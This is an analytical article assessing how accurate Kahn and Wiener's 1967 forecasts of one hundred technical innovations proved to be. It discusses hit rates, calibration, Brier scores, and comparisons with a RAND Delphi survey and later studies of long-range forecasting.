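# Kahn and Wiener's "The Year 2000" forecasts as a test of long-range futurism

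## The book and its hundred technical innovations

*The Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years* is a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a private policy research center in New York State. Most of its 431 pages deal with economic growth, world politics and possible wars. Five pages contain a numbered list of one hundred technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely to arrive before the century ended. The list continued to attract interest long after publication because people could check it once the century was over. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half of the hundred innovations had arrived on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communication had.

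That result could mean that Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident, that a list like theirs can't prove much about forecasting either way, or that people can forecast a field decades ahead if its trends are steady enough. The question matters to anyone trying to predict when artificial intelligence will reach a given ability, because very few old technology forecasts are both this long and this easy to check.

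### Kahn, Wiener and the Hudson Institute

Kahn (1922–1983) studied physics at UCLA and Caltech, then worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a California research center funded mainly by the US Air Force, according to the Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Hudson Institute*. In his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, he asked how a country might fight and survive a nuclear war, in a tone that many readers found appalling. Stanley Kubrick drew on the book for *Dr. Strangelove*. In 1961 Kahn left RAND to start the Hudson Institute with Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen. Its mission was "to think about the future in unconventional ways", according to the institute's *History & Values*.

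At first that meant military matters. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) writes that Kahn turned from strategy to the study of the long-range future, then called futurology, in the mid-1960s. By then Hudson had a staff of at least 80.

Wiener had been a friend of Singer's at Harvard Law School and was among the first to join the Hudson Institute, in the summer of 1961. He later advised the Nixon administration on urban policy and taught technology management. In *Hudson Institute Mourns the Loss of Founding Member Anthony J. Wiener*, Singer describes Kahn and Wiener as an odd pair. He says Kahn had a knack for making an idea sound wild, and Wiener would explain the same idea so that it seemed to follow from things everyone already accepted. Singer was paying tribute to a friend, so he was probably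 being somewhat generous. Still, both habits seem to show in the book, where "programmed dreams" appears a few pages from tables of national income.

### The Commission on the Year 2000

The book also had an outside sponsor. In January 1964 Lawrence K. Frank, a social psychologist and retired foundation official, wrote to the president of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society near Boston, to propose a commission on the year 2000. The Academy asked the sociologist Daniel Bell to chair it, and the Carnegie Corporation paid for it. Bell told the story in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a special issue of the Academy's journal, *Daedalus*, that printed the Commission's first papers. The members held their first full meeting in October 1965. Afterward Kahn and his colleagues agreed to write papers on "alternative worlds" and on trend lines for measures such as population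 and national income. Another group, which included the economist Wassily Leontief, wrote papers on the pitfalls of forecasting.

Singer remembered Kahn's agreement with the Academy as dating from about 1963, before Frank's letter. Bell's dates are probably more reliable for the Commission, because he wrote within two years of the first meeting, and Kahn said at that meeting that Hudson had just started trying to describe life in the year 2000. Some of the material may well be older, since Muehlhauser describes the book as five years of Hudson's work on the future, cobbled together.

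The Commission had mixed feelings about lists of inventions. Bell wrote in Daedalus that no reliable method of forecasting existed, even for technology, and that the serious work was defining alternatives for society to choose among. He also complained about the public's appetite for "gadgets". Kahn told the first meeting that people did plenty of technological extrapolation but did it without imagination and almost ignored innovations they knew were coming. The list of a hundred innovations appears some seventy pages after Bell's complaint and seems to respond to Kahn's criticism.

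### Trends, surprises and the standard world

In *The Year 2000*, a lecture at Tufts University with the same title as the book, Kahn gave a few reasons for looking thirty-three years ahead rather than ten. Ten years is too short for many problems, such as developing poor countries or repairing cities, while twenty or thirty is enough to get something done. A long view might also help a government judge policies by more than their immediate effects, although Kahn admitted that nobody yet did such studies well enough to trust their guidance. There was also an element of play, since a grant paid for the work and Hudson did not owe a client a finished product.

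Kahn and Wiener's article in Daedalus, which covers much the same ground as the opening chapter of the book, sets out the method. It starts from what they called the "multifold trend", a bundle of thirteen tendencies in Western society that they expected to continue at least until 2000:

1. increasingly "sensate" cultures, a term from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin that means roughly worldly, empirical and pleasure-seeking
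2. middle-class, bureaucratic and "meritocratic" elites
3. the accumulation of scientific and technological knowledge
4. the institutionalization of change, especially through research and development
5. worldwide industrialization
6. growing affluence and, more recently, leisure
7. population growth
8. the declining importance of farming, fishing, forestry, hunting and mining
9. urbanization
10. literacy and education
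11. a growing capability for mass destruction
12. a faster tempo of change
13. the spread of all these tendencies around the world

In the lecture, Kahn traced the bundle of trends back about a thousand years and argued that a trend that old would probably last another thirty, with some temporary reversals. In the article, he and Wiener counted Puritan England, Stalinism and Hitlerism among the countercurrents. If Hitler's Germany counts as a temporary setback, the trend is very hard to refute, and for the same reason it is of little use in forecasting any one generation.

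Kahn and Wiener then divided the century into thirds and asked what a sensible observer in 1900 or 1933 would have expected of the next thirty-three years. They thought no individual or research group would have predicted most of what happened. The first third brought a world war, the fall of five dynasties, the rise of the Soviet Union and the Great Depression. The second brought another world war, mass murder, the end of the colonial empires and the Cold War.

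Kahn and Wiener deliberately left invasion, revolution, famine and depression out of their forecast. They projected population, literacy, national income and other measurable quantities forward, in line with the multifold trend and what people expected at the time, and called the result a "surprise-free" projection, one "that seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". This differs from simple extrapolation. Extrapolating world population gave about 7.2 billion people in 2000, while the surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion because it took in other evidence about where growth was heading. "Surprise-free" also did not mean probable. Kahn and Wiener wrote that thirty-three years without many political and technological surprises would itself be very surprising.

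Kahn and Wiener used the projection to build a "standard world", a fairly detailed and coherent picture of the year 2000, and eight "canonical variations" of it. Two variations describe a world whose nations cooperate more closely, three describe an inward-looking world, and three describe a world in greater disarray, though even these include no large central war. Kahn and Wiener acknowledged how much they had invented, explaining that no course of events over such a long period is much more likely than the rest, so a forecaster who wants to explore any predictions must to some extent "make them up".

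Kahn and Wiener also gave ranges. The gross national product of the United States was about $692 billion in 1965, and their forecasts for 2000 ran from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars. The list of a hundred innovations in the article has no high and low versions, and no version for a world in disarray. A score for the hundred therefore covers only one part of the book and barely tests the scenarios, which Kahn and Wiener cared about more.

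### How they chose the hundred

The Daedalus article lists the hundred innovations under the heading "Science and Technology". Kahn and Wiener wrote that the list was meant to give "a quick impression" of the last third of the century. They did not mention a poll of experts or a model. In a note, they thanked four people for useful suggestions.

Kahn and Wiener required each innovation to be important enough to make a significant change by itself, and they excluded obvious small improvements on what already existed. The change could be spectacular, like rocket travel across an ocean in half an hour, widespread, like paper clothes, or enormously important to a few people, like a convenient artificial kidney.

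Kahn and Wiener ordered the list by how welcome the innovations would be, not by probability or field of technology. They meant the first twenty-five as clear progress, at least for readers "in favor of 'progress'", but saw objections even here. Lasers, for example, might make missile defense effective and so speed up the arms race. The next twenty-five were controversial, raising worries about privacy, the spread of nuclear weapons, or the power of governments and companies over individuals. Many people would want the state to hold some of them back.

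Kahn and Wiener had a looser rationale for the last fifty innovations. They included them because they were interesting, and to show that a list of a hundred almost certain and very significant innovations "can be produced fairly easily". Half of the list is therefore there partly to show how much was coming. Continuing to a hundred for this reason is a strange way to assemble a list meant as forecasts, since a forecaster who wanted a good score would have stopped at the entries that inspired the most confidence.

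A few entries, in the wording of the article, give the flavor:

| Number | Entry | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | "More reliable and longer-range weather forecasting" | Clear progress |
| 16 | "Relatively effective appetite and weight control" | Clear progress |
| 35 | "Human hibernation for relatively extensive periods (months to years)" | Controversial |
| 40 | "Capability to choose the sex of unborn children" | Controversial |
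| 66 | "New techniques for keeping physically fit or acquiring physical skills" | Last fifty |
| 67 | "Commercial extraction of oil from shale" | Last fifty |
| 82 | "Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers" | Last fifty |
| 87 | "Programmed dreams" | Last fifty |

The entries vary widely in how specific they are. Number 82 is easy to check, because households either can or can't receive a broadcast directly from a satellite. Number 66, which predicts new ways to exercise, is much harder to judge. Somebody will almost certainly come up with one in thirty-three years, so a generous judge would pass the entry automatically, while a strict judge might require a real breakthrough and fail it. Twenty-one of the hundred entries begin with the word "New". Only two include a price: a very small television set for under $20, and photocopies at under a cent a page. Other entries bundle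 several things together. Number 5, for example, covers hovercraft-style vehicles, aircraft that take off vertically, "superhelicopters" and giant supersonic jets, and does not specify how many of them have to arrive.

The book changed the article's heading from innovations "likely" in the next thirty-three years to innovations "very likely" in the last third of the century. It also added two shorter lists, one of twenty-five "less likely but important possibilities", including "true" artificial intelligence, and one of ten "far-out possibilities". The three lists form a rough scale of confidence, with the hundred innovations at the top.

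### From a famous list to a test

The hundred innovations made the news before the book was published. In August 1967 a New Zealand newspaper ran the N.Z. Press Association's *Year 2000*, a report on the *Daedalus* issue that picked out the pocket telephone, home computers, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Later accounts have also been selective. Martin (2012), in *Anthony J. Wiener, Forecaster of the Future, Is Dead at 81*, the *New York Times* obituary, credited the book with home computers, artificial organs and pagers, but teased it about the moons, which never appeared, and a thirteen-week vacation, which is not among the hundred. The Hudson notice that carries Singer's tribute mentions only successes, including online banking and videoconferencing.

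Anyone can make the book look brilliant or silly by choosing which entries to cite. A fair test has to count every entry, and a few terms are useful for doing so. A *long-range forecast* is a forecast about something at least ten years ahead. A *hit* is a predicted innovation that judges consider to have arrived by the end of 2000. A list's *hit rate* is the share of its forecasts that were hits. *Calibration* is the match between how confident forecasters say they are and how often their forecasts come true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance, about ninety of them should happen.

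The hundred forecasts suit such a test unusually well because there are enough of them to give a meaningful percentage and they share a single deadline, which has passed. They were also made by leading futurists, in a book that Kahn's biographer B. Bruce-Briggs, quoted by Muehlhauser, called "the single most important work in the field".

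## The case that the forecasts failed

Several people have counted how many of the hundred innovations arrived on time, and the most careful count came to a little under half. Whether that is a failure depends on how many Kahn and Wiener expected, which is harder to establish because they described their confidence in several ways that don't quite agree.

### Eight judges and a five-point scale

Albright recruited eight judges with experience across a range of scientific fields, some from industry and some from universities. Each judge independently gave every entry one of five ratings, which Muehlhauser reproduces:

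1. *Bingo*: a truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. *Okay*: a good prediction that came true
3. *Not Yet*: something that might happen but hadn't happened so far
4. *Oops*: just wrong
5. *What?*: short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings for each entry and counted the entry as a hit if the average was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser reports that about 45% of the hundred entries were hits. An abstract of Albright's study gives the share that did not occur as "more than 55-60%", so the true hit rate may be slightly lower.

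These were the four best-rated and four worst-rated entries, in shortened form:

| Best rated | Worst rated |
|---|---|
| 71. Cheap, high-capacity communication, both worldwide and local | 35. Human hibernation for months or years |
| 74. Pervasive business use of computers | 27. Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power |
| 82. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes | 79. Cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defense |
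| 1. Many uses for lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent of lasers) | 19. Human hibernation for hours or days |

Hibernation takes up two of the four places on the right, so Kahn and Wiener paid twice for one bad idea.

The judges differed greatly in how many entries they passed. They agreed most about clear entries, such as satellite broadcasts, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Some of their disagreement was therefore about what Kahn and Wiener meant, and better knowledge of technology wouldn't have settled it.

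The averaging rule also has some odd results. If two judges give an entry a 1, five give it a 2 and one gives it a 5, the average is 2.125 and the entry counts as a miss, even though seven of the eight think the innovation arrived. An entry that gets a 1 from four judges and a 3 from the other four averages exactly 2.0 and counts as a hit, although half the panel thinks the innovation hasn't arrived.

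This happens because the scale mixes up whether an innovation arrived with how impressive the judge found the prediction. One judge's 3 has to be offset by another judge's 1, which is reserved for remarkable predictions. If an innovation arrived but no judge was impressed, every judge must therefore give it a 2, since seven 2s and a single 3 also average 2.125, which is too high to count. Muehlhauser notes that averaging is technically the wrong way to treat ranked categories. He guesses that it makes little difference to the overall picture, though he didn't have the individual ratings to check. The rule may well have excluded some of Kahn and Wiener's correct but less impressive predictions, but it would have to have excluded about 45 for the true total to be ninety.

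### Other people's verdicts

The British economist John Kay (1998) reviewed the *Daedalus* version of the list in *The future is not what it used to be*. He didn't count hits and misses, but he thought Kahn and Wiener had got a lot right in electronics and very little anywhere else. The misses he listed include personal flying platforms, undersea colonies, programmed dreams and effective weight control, about which he added, "I wish they had been right."

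Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, repeated the exercise because it bothered him that Albright had found fewer than half the forecasts accurate. Hines had found that his own and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67% accurate, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 78% for himself. Hines graded the hundred entries himself, trying to be tough, and decided that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close. He already knew Albright's result when he started, which makes his count a less independent check. Still, as a professional futurist and self-described soft grader, he had some reason to find more hits than Albright, and he found only a few more.

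Any count depends partly on how the scorer treats near misses. When only some of the inventions listed in an entry had arrived, Hines could call the entry close, while Albright's judges had to decide whether it counted as correct. Scorers also have to decide whether an innovation must be in use or merely possible. Kay counted automated grocery and department stores as a miss because people didn't want them, even though he thought they were technically feasible. Another reader could fairly say that forecast was right about the technology but wrong about shoppers.

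None of these scorers found close to 90 hits. Hines would have reached 74 if he had counted as hits all the entries he thought had come close.

### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

The charge against Kahn and Wiener is overconfidence, meaning that their forecasts came true less often than their stated confidence implied. A hit rate of 45% isn't bad in itself, since forecasters who gave each entry a 45% chance would have been perfectly calibrated.

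The main evidence is a passage on page 50, just before the book's list of one hundred innovations. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each entry "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and usually long before. They added that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, they expected about twice as many as did.

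The passage also suggests how the list could have gone wrong. In every field, some responsible expert is more optimistic than the rest, so accepting any entry that has such an expert's support produces a list of the most optimistic opinions in each field. This may do little harm if the compilers then remove the weak entries, but Kahn and Wiener said they would keep nearly all of them.

Muehlhauser considers a milder interpretation, in which Kahn and Wiener agreed that 90–95% of the entries had "a great likelihood" of arriving, but meant by that a probability of something like 65% to 90%. This reading has some appeal, because many of the entries are so radical and specific that it's hard to imagine anyone expecting nearly all of them. But the forecasts still fail under it. If Kahn and Wiener gave ninety entries a 65% chance and the other ten no chance, they should have expected about 58 hits.

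Muehlhauser rejects the milder interpretation because of what Kahn and Wiener wrote about their next list, the 25 "less likely but important possibilities". They called success there "substantially less likely" and described the entries as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". An even money bet has a 50% chance, and changing the odds by a factor of five in either direction gives a range from 16.67% (one to five) to 83.33% (five to one). If every entry on the less likely list was less probable than every one of the hundred, then Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred a probability above 83.33%.

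That inference probably relies too heavily on a casual phrase. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the hundred were more likely on average, even if the strongest of the 25 were as likely as the weakest of the hundred. Averages of 75% for the hundred and 45% for the 25 could fit what they wrote about both lists.

Their earlier article in Daedalus is better evidence that they were highly confident. It introduced the hundred items as areas where innovation "will almost certainly occur", which is very hard to reconcile with 65%. A defender could reply that predicting innovation in an area is a weaker claim than predicting a particular invention, since weather control research could advance without anyone controlling the weather. But the passage in the book concerns whether "the innovation will be achieved", which is the stronger claim.

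Kahn and Wiener don't seem to have chosen these words very carefully. The book has the stronger heading, but there they also softened the sentence introducing the list, calling innovation in the hundred areas only "probable". Overall, the wording supports a figure of around 85% or 90% better than 65%, though it doesn't rule out the lower figure.

### The claim that they weren't predicting

Kahn and Wiener offered another defense in the book's opening pages, where they called the work "a framework for speculation" and denied that it was an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Daniel Bell wrote in his introduction that nobody pretended single events could be predicted. On this view, anyone who marks the hundred innovations right or wrong has misunderstood their purpose.

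Muehlhauser takes the disclaimer to cover the big scenarios and not the concrete technical claims, and the rest of the book supports him. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they did not believe any of the ten far-out possibilities would occur by 2000, "or perhaps ever", which is a forecast in the ordinary sense. They also suspected that construction of fast-breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, would start in the mid-1970s and become widespread in the 1980s and 1990s, but that didn't happen.

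Kahn and Wiener explained that when they gave a range for a quantity, they would bet on it at odds of perhaps two to one, five to one or twenty to one. Their ranges were therefore predictions, even if they called them something else.

In the same passage, Kahn and Wiener also said that odds of this kind conveyed their confidence in a prediction but often not "the confidence we feel in our confidence". They added that they would bet only small sums and had not always studied the question closely. This admission may explain why they wrote "almost certainly" above an entry on hibernation. But it doesn't change what the odds mean, and if they had little faith in a 90% estimate, they should have lowered it.

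### What the overconfidence cost

The Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of a set of forecasts, is the mean squared error of their probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the probability given in each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

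Suppose Kahn and Wiener gave every one of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 arrived. Each hit adds 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and each miss adds 0.9 squared, or 0.81. The hits add up to 0.45 and the misses to 44.55, so the average across the hundred is 0.45. Someone who knew nothing about technology and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

| Chance given to every entry | Hits expected | Brier score with 45 hits |
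|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.45 |
| 83.33% | 83 | 0.39 |
| 65% | 65 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

Even at 65%, Kahn and Wiener score worse than the person who knows nothing. The table is a little unfair to them because it uses the same confidence for every forecast. If they were privately surer about computers and communication, where Albright counted about 80% of the forecasts as hits, their real score would be better. We also can't tell from the score whether they knew more than other people in 1967, because nobody then asked a panel of experts about the same hundred innovations.

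Most people are somewhat overconfident. Muehlhauser cites a 1982 review of calibration studies by Lichtenstein and colleagues, which found that when untrained people felt 90% sure of an answer to a medium or hard general knowledge question, they were right 70% to 80% of the time. If Kahn and Wiener were about 90% sure of their forecasts and right 45% of the time, they were much more overconfident than that. Muehlhauser suspects that thirty-three-year forecasts are harder to calibrate than quiz answers, and he had seen no sign that either man had practiced calibration.

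### One mistake or fifty-five

Bad luck could also explain part of the shortfall, because the errors were probably correlated. The two hibernation entries were likely to fail together, and so were several of the entries on nuclear power and nuclear explosives. If the hundred innovations had been independent and each really had a 90% chance, the number of hits would almost always have fallen between about 80 and 98, and 45 would have been practically impossible.

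Under Kay's explanation, many more of the misses would share a cause. He thought that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. Travelers crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and in six hours by jet thirty years later, but after another thirty years the journey had hardly changed. If Kahn and Wiener assumed that the earlier pace would continue, that one mistake could have made dozens of their forecasts wrong.

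A rough calculation shows how much correlation matters. It treats the hundred innovations as ten bundles of ten, with everything in a bundle arriving or failing together. If each bundle has a 90% chance of arriving, five or fewer of the ten will arrive about once in 600 tries. If each has a 65% chance, that happens about one time in four. Correlation therefore does little to explain the poor result if Kahn and Wiener were 90% sure, but if they only meant 65%, they could plausibly say they were unlucky.

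The less likely list is even more sensitive to correlation. Suppose each of its 25 entries had a one in six chance, the lowest that Kahn and Wiener's odds allow, so that they should have expected about four hits. If the entries were independent, the probability of no hits would be (5/6)^25, or about 1%, and a scorer who found none could reasonably conclude that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident here too. But if the entries formed five independent groups, each coming true or failing as a whole, that probability would rise to about 40%, and finding no hits would be very weak evidence of overconfidence.

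### Innovations that came late

Some of the misses have since come true. Entry 68 was "Recoverable boosters for economic space launching". NASA recovered and reused the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters from the 1980s on, but the Shuttle never made launches cheap. SpaceX first landed an orbital rocket's booster in December 2015 and first reused one in 2017. By late 2025 it had flown a single booster more than thirty times.

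Effective weight control, the failed forecast that Kay regretted, took even longer. In 2021, twenty-one years after the deadline, the US Food and Drug Administration approved semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite, for long-term weight management. People who took it in the main trial lost about 15% of their body weight on average, which is a good match for "Relatively effective appetite and weight control".

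Shale oil is a less certain case. Since about 2010, American companies have produced large amounts of oil from shale by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock, and most US crude oil now comes from shale and similar formations. In 1967, though, "oil from shale" usually meant mining a different kind of rock and heating it to extract oil. Entry 67, "Commercial extraction of oil from shale", has come true as written, but probably not in the way Kahn and Wiener had in mind.

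In a test of calibration, an innovation that arrived after 2000 still counts as a miss, because the deadline was part of the forecast. Kahn and Wiener expected most of the innovations "long before" 2000. Without a deadline, a forecaster could hardly be proved wrong, because any invention that hasn't appeared might still appear later.

Some of Kahn and Wiener's mistakes were about timing. They were right that engineers would learn to reuse boosters and that chemists would find a drug to control appetite, but each took around fifty years instead of thirty-three or fewer. A historian of ideas may count that as foresight, but it would have been little help to someone who had planned a space program or a health service around having these technologies by 2000.

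Even if late successes counted, the list would fall short of the confidence that Kahn and Wiener seem to have had in it. About 45 of the 55 misses would have to come true eventually to bring the total to ninety correct forecasts, and people still can't hibernate for months, program their dreams or light their cities with artificial moons.

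## The case that the list proves little

Much of the case that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident comes from Muehlhauser's 2016 study, but three years later he doubted that anyone could learn much from old forecasts like theirs. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) asks how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be and how much people should rely on them. The answer mattered to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) because its staff make long-range forecasts about the grants they investigate.

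Most of the arguments he had seen rested on a few examples, chosen to make past forecasters look either brilliant or foolish. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of long-range forecasts and found a handful, including Albright's. He then gathered old forecasts to score himself, but decided that the work would cost more than the results were worth. Finally, he went to the researchers behind a large study of technology forecasts, whose methods he thought unusually transparent, and commissioned a new study from them. After all this he concluded that it was "difficult to learn much of value" from past exercises, for seven reasons:

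1. Forecasters often word their forecasts too vaguely for anyone to judge them.
2. The information needed to check a forecast may be secret, unreliable or missing.
3. Forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence.
4. There is usually no baseline, meaning a simple rival forecast that shows how hard the questions were.
5. Forecasters often have little incentive to be accurate.
6. Very few studies can show what made some forecasts better than others.
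7. Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasts that people want to make now.

### How well the reasons fit the hundred

Vagueness is a problem for some entries. Entry 7, on better weather forecasting, would have come true even if forecasts had improved half as much as they did. But Muehlhauser notes that a judge can still score a vague forecast if every reasonable interpretation gives the same answer. For example, Kahn and Wiener didn't specify how many people had to be able to hibernate for months or years (entry 35), but the forecast was false however many they meant, because nobody could.

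Missing information is much less of a problem. A government might conceivably have hidden an effective missile defense (entry 79), but few other entries raise even that doubt. Kahn and Wiener's forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged fourteen and over in 2000 is harder to check, despite its precision. Muehlhauser uses it as an example of this difficulty, and the researchers he commissioned found two sources that differed by 13%, one of which counted only people aged fifteen and over.

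Kahn and Wiener were also unusually open about their confidence. Most forecasters in the exercises that Muehlhauser examined gave no indication of theirs, or used words like "likely", which can stand for very different probabilities. Kahn and Wiener gave their 90–95% figure and kept less probable ideas on separate lists. But they didn't give a probability for each entry, so readers can't tell whether they doubted the weakest ones.

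Kahn and Wiener had little incentive to be accurate. Kahn would have been 78 in 2000 and died in 1983. Muehlhauser knew of no prominent long-range study whose authors or funders had gone back to check the forecasts. Forecasters had more to gain from being bold, and Bell complained in Daedalus that people encouraged spectacular predictions to "enhance the game and attract attention". The contributors must have known that checking was an issue, since the article right after Kahn and Wiener's was "Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?" by the political scientist Fred Iklé.

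It is also hard to say why the entries on computing and communication did better than the rest. Those fields may have followed steady trends, Kahn and Wiener may have known them well, or the entries may have been worded in a way that made them easier to fulfill.

A modern forecaster could fairly object that Kahn and Wiener meant the list only to give a quick impression. Muehlhauser says many of his colleagues had trained in calibration and knew to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before). But he admits they also wrote most of their forecasts quickly and imprecisely, so it isn't obvious that they should expect to do better than Kahn and Wiener.

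### What a baseline would add

The lack of a baseline is the most serious of these problems. A forecaster can get nearly everything right by choosing easy questions, such as whether the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. A forecaster can also look perfectly calibrated by giving a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin. Without some measure of how difficult the forecasts were, a hit rate of 45% could come from a very good forecaster or a very bad one.

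Muehlhauser suggests two simple baselines, a poll of broadly educated people taken at the time of the forecasts and a straight line drawn through past data. A third is the score someone would get by choosing at random. The psychologist Philip Tetlock could calculate this in his long study of political experts because he gave them fixed sets of answers. If the question is whether a country's borders will expand, shrink or stay the same, a random choice has a one in three chance of being right. Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts don't have sets of answers like that. Hibernation either arrives by 2000 or doesn't, but that doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely.

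Suppose a pollster in 1967 had read the hundred forecasts to a group of college graduates, and they had given each a 20% chance of coming true. With 45 hits, their Brier score would have been 0.31, where lower is better. Kahn and Wiener would have scored 0.45 if they had given every forecast a 90% chance, so the graduates would have beaten them despite greatly underestimating the number of hits. If Kahn and Wiener meant only 65%, they would have scored 0.29 and narrowly won. If the graduates had said 45% for every forecast, they would have scored about 0.25 and beaten both of Kahn and Wiener's scores.

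A baseline would therefore help to show whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than other people. It would be a weak defense against the charge of overconfidence, because if the questions were very hard, they should have given lower probabilities.

### The RAND survey as a partial baseline

The nearest thing to a baseline is a survey of experts that Gordon and Helmer ran at the RAND Corporation, Kahn's former employer, and described in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Over the previous year, they approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half of the respondents worked for RAND or advised it. The respondents served on six panels, covering scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

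Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi technique, in which each expert answers alone, sees a summary of everyone's answers and some of the reasons for disagreement, and then answers again. The experts never debate face to face, so that persuasive speakers or a reluctance to back down in public won't sway the group. The study had four rounds, about two months apart.

Each expert on the science panel estimated the probability that each innovation would arrive in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to work out the year by which each expert gave the innovation an even chance of arriving, then took the median of those years. For "reliable weather forecasts" the median was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

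Several of the items resemble entries on Kahn and Wiener's lists:

| Innovation | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | RAND experts' even-odds date | Arrived by 2000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better weather forecasting | Among the hundred (7) | 1975 | Yes, on a loose reading |
| Reusable rocket boosters | Among the hundred (68) | By 1984 | In part, but not cheaply |
| Effective ground-based missile defense | Among the hundred (79) | By 1984 | No |
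| Fusion power | On the less likely list | 1986 | No |
| Permanent base on the Moon | On the less likely list | By 1984 | No |

RAND's experts made the same mistake about missile defense. Kahn and Wiener were rightly more cautious than those experts about fusion and the Moon.

Kahn and Wiener did worse on hibernation. The RAND science panel's median date for a long coma that would allow "a form of time travel" was no earlier than 2600. The two forecasts are only loosely comparable, because Kahn and Wiener put suspended animation for years or centuries on their less likely list and kept only shorter hibernation among the hundred. Still, the panel seems to have been far more skeptical about the whole idea.

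The RAND answers also suggest how far the most optimistic experts could differ from their colleagues. On the science panel, the median date for teaching people by recording information directly onto the brain was 2600, but a quarter of the panel thought it had at least an even chance of happening by 1997.

These few matches suggest, but don't establish, that Kahn and Wiener were no more gullible than the experts of their day. The wording of the matched forecasts differs, and someone else could choose other matches. The panel's even-odds date of 1986 for fusion shows only that it put the chance of fusion by 2000 at more than half. The two sources also aren't fully independent. Kahn had left RAND only in 1961, so he probably knew some of the respondents and may well have read their forecasts.

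### Other attempts to score long-range forecasts

The study that Muehlhauser commissioned, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), covers both the RAND survey and *The Year 2000*. It includes 769 forecasts from 16 documents about technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Researchers could determine the outcomes of 435 forecasts, and Mullins excluded 12 extreme cases from the main analysis, leaving 423.

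Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could therefore be off by three years, and a thirty-three-year forecast by about ten. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of eleven to twenty years, and 37% for those of more than twenty. Mullins concluded that forecasts for one time frame were no more accurate than those for another.

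That sounds like good news for long-range forecasting, but the wider window for distant dates explains much of it. To estimate how well a random guess would do, Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the window is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, so a guess has a (1 + 0.6*t*)/59 chance of success. That is about 12% at ten years and 35% at thirty-three. Averaging these chances within each time frame gives the following comparison:

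| Length of forecast | Forecasts | Success rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 124 | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 252 | 37% | 31% |

On these figures, the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guesses, while the longest did only slightly better than guesses. Mullins compared every group with a single figure of 21%, which hides this difference. That figure averages forecasts of one to 36 years, although the study had none shorter than ten. Muehlhauser had good reason to find this model of guessing unconvincing. It assumes that every event will happen within the 59 years, which overstates a guesser's chances on events such as a landing on Mars. The table is therefore weak evidence that accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead, but the equal success rates are no stronger evidence that it doesn't.

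Mullins scored 12 of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* as successes, against 11 of 61 from the RAND survey. This is weak evidence that Kahn and Wiener were twice as good as RAND's experts, because many of their forecasts in the sample are population or workforce figures, such as the share of Atlanta's residents who would be Black, and are unrelated to the list of one hundred. Their success rate of 37.5% is also barely above the 35% that a random guess would score that far ahead.

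The timing rule produces results that would look strange in a test like Albright's. Kahn and Wiener forecast that less developed countries would have three-quarters of the world's people by 2000. Mullins counted this as a failure because those countries reached that share too early, by 1978. Kahn and Wiener also forecast that armed forces would use holograms for satellite reconnaissance in 2000. Mullins counted this as a success because a company was selling holographic maps to military customers in 2010. A judge who asked only what had arrived by 2000 would probably have reversed both decisions.

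Even careful researchers struggled to judge forecasts consistently. Two of the RAND forecasts for 2000 concern weather control. The researchers decided that regional weather control had moved beyond the experimental stage by 1971, because programs were operating, although experts disputed whether they worked. But when they judged the forecast about military use, they decided that weather control had not arrived, because there was no conclusive evidence that anyone could manipulate the weather.

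The choice of documents matters at least as much. In NASA's 1975 report *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded, a far better record than the RAND survey's. Mullins found that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than expert opinion, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND survey. The result could reflect a weakness of expert opinion in general, or only the judgment of the survey's 82 participants in the early 1960s.

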